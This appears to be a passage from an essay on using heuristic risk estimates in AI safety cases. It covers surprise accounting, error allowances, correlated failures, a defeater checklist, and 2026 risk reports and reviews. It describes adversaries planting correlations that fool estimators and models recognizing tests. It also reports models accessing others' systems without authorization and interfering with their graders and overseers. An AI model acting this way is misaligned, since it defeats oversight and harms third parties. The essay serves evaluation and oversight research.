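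Combining the estimate with tests limits the harm an adversary can do by fooling the estimator, but it doesn't make a very small estimate reliable. The adversary still has to pass the tests, so 10,000 clean tests and an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ together guarantee only the bound of 3 in 10,000 that the tests support alone.

We can divide the example with three conditions in the same way. Harm requires all three conditions, so it can't be more common than the rarest of them. Tests of the individual conditions can therefore support an upper bound of a few in a million on the rate of harm, whatever the model's weights. Going from that bound to 10⁻¹⁸ depends entirely on assuming that the conditions are independent.

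### Surprise accounting

If an estimate depends on having found the important structure, an evaluator needs some measure of how much has been found. ARC's proposal is surprise accounting, the method it applied to the smallest network in AlgZoo. In general, an outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of surprise, and the score for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

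An explanation is better when the sum of two terms is lower. The first term counts everything about the explanation that could have been different, and the second measures how unlikely the behavior still looks to someone who knows the explanation.

ARC considers a circuit that has eight input bits, 15 AND and OR gates, and NOT gates on some of the connections. ARC asks why the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

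| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the behavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output has a 50% chance of being TRUE. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit and raises the expected chance to 75%. The NOT gates show that the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises the chance to about 78%, but this small gain hardly justifies the 15 bits it takes to specify them. The remaining gates show that one half is the exact opposite of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE.

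An explanation that also covers untested inputs can get the best score. Suppose someone has tried only 20 of the 256 inputs and seen TRUE each time. The OR gate alone then gives the lowest total, about 9 bits, but leaves the other inputs uncertain. Once they have tried at least 54 inputs with the same result, the full 23-bit explanation has the lowest total, and it also determines the output for the untested inputs, of which there are at most 202.

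The 23-bit explanation also passes ARC's test for completeness, which compares the total number of bits with the amount of selection behind the behavior. The designer of this circuit copied one half from the other, which fixed the pattern that the 23 bits describe, so there should be nothing left to find. However, the bit counts depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice of alternatives. Specifying an OR gate takes one bit if the only other option was an AND gate, but four bits if it could have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates.

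Surprise accounting can miss planted harm when the behavior being scored is a set of clean tests. For example, the parity circuit with 20 extra bits does harm on about 3 inputs in 100 million. An estimator that misses the parity structure gives harm almost no probability, so 10,000 clean tests add almost no surprise. Describing the structure could add as many as 155 bits to the explanation and would make the clean tests very slightly more surprising. The explanation that omits the harmful structure therefore has the lowest total.

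ARC's answer is again to build the explanation alongside training, which nobody has yet done for a realistic network.

### Reach, cost and failure

All three kinds of evidence also depend on a detector that recognizes the harm in question.

| | Random tests | Compact proof | Heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Any network people can run, for harm rates down to about 3/n | Useful bounds for whole networks only on very small models | No lower limit in principle; tested down to about one in 57 million on random networks |
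| Cost | About 3/p clean runs to support a rate of p | Work to understand the network, plus computation that rises steeply for tighter bounds | As much arithmetic as 5,695 runs in that test; for trained networks, possibly a second training run to build the explanation |
| Assumptions | Inputs in use follow the tested distribution, and the model behaves the same way there | Inputs follow the stated distribution, and the written argument is correct | The explanation includes every connection that matters |
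| What an adversary can do | Keep the harm rarer than 3/n, or make the model recognize tests | Make the bound too weak to use | Plant a correlation that the explanation omits |
| How it fails | Clean tests, followed by harm in use | A bound that is true but uninformative | A very small number that is wrong, with no warning |

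## Wording the safety case

A developer who wants to release a model has to turn an estimate, along with any tests and proofs, into an argument that others can check. One way to do this is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Six British industries already used safety cases when *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for advanced AI. If the evidence includes a heuristic estimate, the wording needs particular care, because a number like 10⁻¹² can make a weak argument look like a guarantee.

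### How a safety case is built

The main claim for the AI engineering assistant might be that it has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year of use, a threshold Clymer and colleagues give as an example. The argument splits this into smaller claims, such as that nobody can steal the weights, that the detector C recognizes catastrophic suggestions, and that the assistant almost never makes one. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a security test, the detector's results on designs known to be harmful, or a heuristic estimate. A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might fail, such as "the estimator missed a correlation".

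Developers often draw the safety case as a flow chart in goal structuring notation. They can also give each box a probability and combine the probabilities into an overall risk.

Clymer and colleagues recommend building the case in six steps. The developer describes the whole system and where it will run, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies any assumptions about the setting. Then the developer divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part alone, and assesses the risk from parts acting together. A heuristic estimate for one model helps only with assessing the risk from that model alone. It doesn't cover a catastrophe that requires two models, each doing something that C classifies as harmless.

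Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it behaves well even though it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisors vouch for it. The claim that a capable system behaves well is hard to defend because evaluations can miss rare inputs that make it misbehave. The paper discusses two ways to address this problem. One is to show that only a model faking good behavior would cause a catastrophe, and that the model in question isn't faking. The other is to read from the model's internals whether it believes its actions are harmless. As of 2024, both probably required fundamental research advances. A reliable heuristic estimate would be another way to address the problem.

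The period a safety claim covers matters as much as its threshold. If the assistant gets a billion queries a day, keeping the yearly probability of a catastrophe below 0.1% requires a harm rate below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per query. Even a rate of 10⁻¹² per query gives a 31% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year.

In a later paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how confident they could be in an argument that a model can't give much help to cyberattackers. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, though trying can improve the case. To make the judgments easier to reproduce, they proposed having a panel of language models score the evidence. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

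### Four conclusions, from strongest to weakest

A developer could use a heuristic estimate to support four different conclusions. The first three example sentences in the table apply to a model with an estimate of 10⁻¹² for a year of use. The fourth applies to a model whose estimate is above the developer's limit of 10⁻⁶.

| Conclusion | Model sentence | Can a heuristic estimate support it? |
|---|---|---|
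| Unconditional bound | "The probability of a catastrophe in the first year is at most 10⁻¹²." | No |
| Conditional bound | "If the network contains no dependence beyond those we list, the probability is at most 2 × 10⁻¹²." | Yes, if the developer also proves how large the calculation's error can be under that condition |
| Best guess with an allowance | "Our best guess is 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from the chance that the argument behind our 10⁻¹² estimate is wrong." | Yes, if the allowance has evidence of its own |
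| Warning | "The estimate is 10⁻⁴, which is above our limit of 10⁻⁶, so we will not release the model until we understand why." | Yes, if false alarms are rare |

A heuristic estimate does not support the unconditional bound because it has no guarantee, and a planted correlation can make it wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The conditional bound "If the three conditions are independent, the harm rate is 10⁻¹⁸" is true of any detector whose conditions each hold on one input in a million, even if they always hold together and the actual harm rate is 10⁻⁶. The bound is informative only once someone has checked that the conditions are independent, though it does identify what a reviewer needs to check.

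It also needs an error margin, because cumulant propagation is only approximate even when the list of dependences is complete. The model sentence therefore allows twice the estimate.

### Should a low estimate count for less than a high one?

The most modest way to use an estimate is as a warning, so that a high estimate counts against release but a low one adds little support for it.

Suppose that one in ten of the networks that developers submit for review is dangerous, and that an estimator gives a high estimate for 60% of the dangerous networks and 5% of the safe ones. A high estimate then raises the chance that a network is dangerous from 10% to 57%, and a low one lowers it to 4.5%.

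Now suppose that whoever built the dangerous networks knew how the estimator works, and that the estimator catches only 6% of them. A low estimate then leaves the chance that a network is dangerous at 9.9%, which is almost no reassurance. A high estimate raises it only to 12%, because most high estimates are now false alarms. If the estimator raised false alarms on 1% of safe networks instead of 5%, a high estimate would still raise the chance to 40%. So a warning can remain useful when an adversary is present, but only if false alarms are rare.

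A high risk estimate deserves more weight than a low one because an adversary who wants a network approved has every reason to lower its estimate and none to raise it. A high estimate also gives investigators somewhere to start, since they can look at which internal conditions contribute most to it. If it is a false alarm, the developer can point out the connection the estimate missed, and the evaluator can check it. A low estimate that is wrong offers no such lead. A false alarm also does less harm, because it delays a release, while a missed danger could cause a catastrophe.

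However, heuristic estimates can easily be too high. For one of the small formulas described earlier, multiplying means gives a harm rate of 1/8 even though the true rate is zero. Someone who wanted to block a competitor's release could also submit only the arguments that raise the estimate. If a low estimate earned no credit, developers would have little reason to calculate one.

Giving a low estimate no weight would also be inconsistent. The chance of danger, averaged over every possible result, has to equal the original 10%, so if a high estimate raises it, a low estimate must lower it at least slightly. In the first example, 10.5% of estimates are high and 89.5% are low, and 10.5% × 57% + 89.5% × 4.5% comes to about 10%.

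"Counts for little" therefore seems the right wording for a low estimate when the evaluator doesn't trust the network's developer. A low estimate deserves more credit if the developer is worried only about accidents and hasn't trained the model to lower the estimate. The rule also gives a developer with a high estimate a reason to look hard for arguments that lower it, and a developer with a low estimate a reason to stop looking. The evaluator should fix the amount of searching in advance, so that it doesn't depend on the result.

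### Allowing for a wrong argument

A developer who wants to state a probability has to include the chance that the argument for it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the risk of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability given that the argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the probability we want is

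P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the estimate for a year of use is 10⁻¹², there is a 1% chance that an independence assumption fails, and the risk in that case is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻¹² × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The result is ten million times the estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the failure term. The table shows how the result changes with each number.

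| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument fails | Risk if it fails | Probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1% | 1 in 10 | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻¹² | 50% | 1 in 10 | 5% |

Making the estimate a million times smaller would barely lower the total risk, because the failure term would stay the same. To bring that term down to 10⁻¹², the developer would need an argument with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, assuming a one-in-a-thousand risk if it is wrong. The developer would do better to test the independence assumption than to lower the estimate further.

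*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Any realistic chance of an error in the reasoning behind such a figure is far larger than the figure itself. The same is true of the estimate for the detector with 20 directions, which was also 10⁻⁴⁰.

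When a risk estimate is close to zero, allowing for error pushes the probability up, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

#### Rates per query

The formula can mislead if the numbers are rates per query instead of probabilities for the whole year. Suppose the argument has a 99% chance of being sound, and the rate of catastrophes per query is 10⁻¹² if it is sound and 10⁻³ if it isn't. The average rate is again about 10⁻⁵, which at a billion queries a day gives an average of 10,000 catastrophes a day. But the first day would almost certainly bring none if the argument is sound, and about a million if it isn't. The probability of at least one that day is about 1.1%, and a safety case should report that figure.

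Keeping the two possibilities separate also shows where testing helps. A model that does harm on one query in a thousand has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 random tests, so a clean result nearly rules out such a model. The remaining danger is harm too rare for the tests to catch, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Where the 1% could come from

Ord and colleagues break an argument into theory, model and calculations, and multiply the chances that each is adequate. For a heuristic estimate, the theory would be the presumption of independence and the belief that large correlations have explanations that someone can find. The model would include the particular explanation, the input distribution D and the detector C, and the calculations would be the estimator's code. If the chance of being adequate is 99.9% for the theory, 99% for the model and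 99.9% for the calculations, the argument has about a 1.2% chance of failing.

Those figures need to be backed by a track record. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found a retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000 and estimated that it would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong around 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

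From evidence like this, Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess. At that rate, an argument with 100 separate calculations would have about a 10% chance of containing a mistake, though many mistakes would be harmless. So 1% is a fairly optimistic allowance for a new method, even if everyone involved is honest. Heuristic estimators have no track record on large trained networks to justify a lower figure.

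#### When somebody wants the argument to fail

Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside, but an evaluator of an adversarially trained model can't. Suppose the independence assumption fails for 1% of honest networks. There is also a 5% chance that somebody hostile controlled the weights, and such a person would fool the estimator 90% of the time. The chance of failure is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90% ≈ 5.5%.

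The risk if the argument fails is also higher. Someone who planted a correlation probably intends to use it, so one in two may be more realistic than one in a thousand. The overall probability of a catastrophe is then about 2.3%, over 2,000 times the 10⁻⁵ calculated before. This figure depends almost entirely on who could have changed the weights, which is a question of security and trust that we can't resolve by improving the estimator.

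An evaluator could try to measure the estimator's weakness by paying people to attack it. If 300 independent attempts to plant an undetected correlation all fail, the same rule as for random tests puts the success rate per attempt below 1% with 95% confidence. This evidence is much weaker if the attempts are all variations on one idea, because they are then not independent.

A real attacker may also have a copy of the estimator and test attempts in private. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 works is over 99.99%, and the attacker only has to submit that one. The evaluator could keep some estimators secret or limit the number of submissions. A complete training record could also help, if someone builds an explainer that can use it. Without measures like these, a 1% allowance seems hard to defend for finished weights from an untrusted source.

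### Separate programs that fail together

Ord and colleagues suggest adding a second, independent argument. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But software engineers have found the assumption of independence unreliable.

Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two programs fail together on one input in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

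Students at two American universities worked independently from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defense problem: using radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs.

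| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected if failures were independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | About 125 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |
| Eight | Less than 10⁻¹² | 2 |

Estimates that assumed independence were wrong by a factor of ten for two or more versions, and by more than a trillion for eight. An estimate that multiplies many small probabilities can be wrong in the same way.

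Some inputs are simply harder than others, so different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions by randomly chosen programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent, and the second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose a tenth of programmers fail on each input in a certain 1% of inputs, and nobody fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 on average, but two versions fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million expected under independence.

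The experiment covered one small problem, so its factor of ten isn't a general correction. Extra versions can still help, since a pair that fails together on one input in 10,000 is safer than a single version that fails on one in 1,000. But the students were trying to write correct programs, whereas an adversary would try to make the failures coincide.

Two arguments for an AI system's safety can fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognizes when it is being tested can appear safe in both random testing and an audit of its motives. Language models on a panel that scores a safety case may also make the same mistakes, because they learned from much of the same data.

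Two arguments that each fail 1% of the time fail together once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 times if a tenth of the errors that defeat one also defeat the other. A developer who multiplies the two failure rates should therefore give evidence for how often the arguments fail together.

### A reviewer's list of defeaters

The defeaters below apply to any safety case that relies on a heuristic estimate. The right-hand column lists the evidence that would answer each one, although in several cases nobody can yet produce it for a large model.

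| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Real inputs differ from the distribution D. | Logs that show how much likelier any kind of input is in use than under D, and enforced limits on what users can send |
| A trigger is so rare under D that even a correct estimate is negligible. | Estimates over special distributions in which the suspected trigger is common, or a safeguard that works without knowing the trigger |
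| The detector C misses some kinds of harm. | Blind tests on harmful outputs that C's designers haven't seen, including outputs from models more capable than C |
| The estimator's accuracy figures come from a different kind of network. | Results on networks of similar size, depth and training, for events whose true rate is known |
| Somebody planted a correlation that the estimator ignores. | Attacks by skilled people who know the method, with the number of attempts and successes |
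| The explanation is false or leaves out inconvenient facts. | A run of an explainer that the evaluator chose before seeing any results |
| The training log doesn't describe these weights. | An exact repeat of the training from starting weights the evaluator chose |
| The developer selected or trained the model for its low estimate. | Estimates for all the discarded models, and a second estimator with different weaknesses that the developer never used in training |
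| The estimator's code contains a mistake. | A separately written version, checked on small circuits with known answers, including some designed to be difficult |
| A safeguard that the case relies on is switched off. | Live records from every route by which people or programs reach the model |
| Two lines of evidence fail for the same reason. | Cases in which one line of evidence failed, with a count of how often the other failed too |
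| The model or its use changes after the review. | An expiry date, and a new estimate after every update |

If a defeater is unanswered, the developer should allow for a greater chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer can't say how much greater, the safety case shouldn't state a probability, and the estimate can serve only as a warning.

A developer is unlikely to think of every defeater, or to look hard for those that would delay a release. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the evaluator read it alongside the safety case. They take the idea from an inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft. The inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on possible failures. If the safety case relies on a heuristic estimate, the outside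 experts would need access to the estimator to build networks that fool it.

They also recommend that auditors keep checking after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case. The factors of RSA-896 would have been such evidence for a model whose trigger depended on them.

### What developers rely on today

Anthropic publishes risk reports that work much like safety cases. The August edition came out on August 14, 2026, and covers models up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment here means a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend.

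Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
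5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to do so for unknown misalignment that affects behavior everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low.

Four lines of evidence support the third claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and an assessment of the finished models. Anthropic concludes from each line that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four lines would rarely be wrong for the same reason. But the finished models could mislead Anthropic's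 assessment by recognizing tests, and earlier models could have done the same. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

The fourth claim is the most relevant to rare triggers. Anthropic acknowledges that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. A working heuristic estimator would be most useful here, because it could address triggers that no test has found. The eighth claim covers someone deliberately planting hidden behavior, and it depends more on security than on any measurement of the model.

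#### Outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

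Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the publication process.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's evidence in other cases where it accepted the conclusion. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) mainly disagreed about how reliably the alignment assessment would have detected a problem, given that the model might know when it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low, but did not agree that Anthropic's evidence was adequate to show it. In November, after a review with much greater access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but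 thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

An argument based on limited capabilities stops being valid as models improve. If METR is right about why the risk was low in July, Anthropic would need a new argument for a more capable model, even if it trained and monitored that model in the same way.

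#### Assumptions that failed in practice

Some defeaters on the reviewer's list have already occurred. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on 133 million contractor chats over about eleven months. A safety case that assumed the filters covered every conversation would have been wrong during that time.

Anthropic described another failure in a securities filing in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. In a cybersecurity test, the instructions indicated that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the system and left them connected. Four models gained unauthorized access to other people's real systems, in sessions that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. An estimate calculated from the models' weights would not have included the chance of that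 misconfiguration.

Anthropic also warned in the filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models. Models have tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them, and some models assigned to assess others have also misbehaved. These incidents are a reason to be cautious about using AI to write explanations for an estimator or to judge whether a defeater has been answered.

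#### No published case uses a heuristic estimate

None of Anthropic's 2026 risk documents lists a heuristic estimate among its main evidence. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relied on experience with earlier models, an analysis of what training rewards, and an assessment of the models' behavior. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview added a detailed account of how the company monitors training. It covers the training data, the tasks the model practices on, and whether training might have taught the model to look good on the assessments themselves. This kind of monitoring can reveal a bad incentive, but it doesn't record how structure forms in the weights, as an explainer would need to.

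As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a safety case that relies on a heuristic estimate in the sense used here. A developer writing one would have trouble supporting even the most modest of the four conclusions, because nobody has measured how often an estimator raises false alarms on large trained networks.
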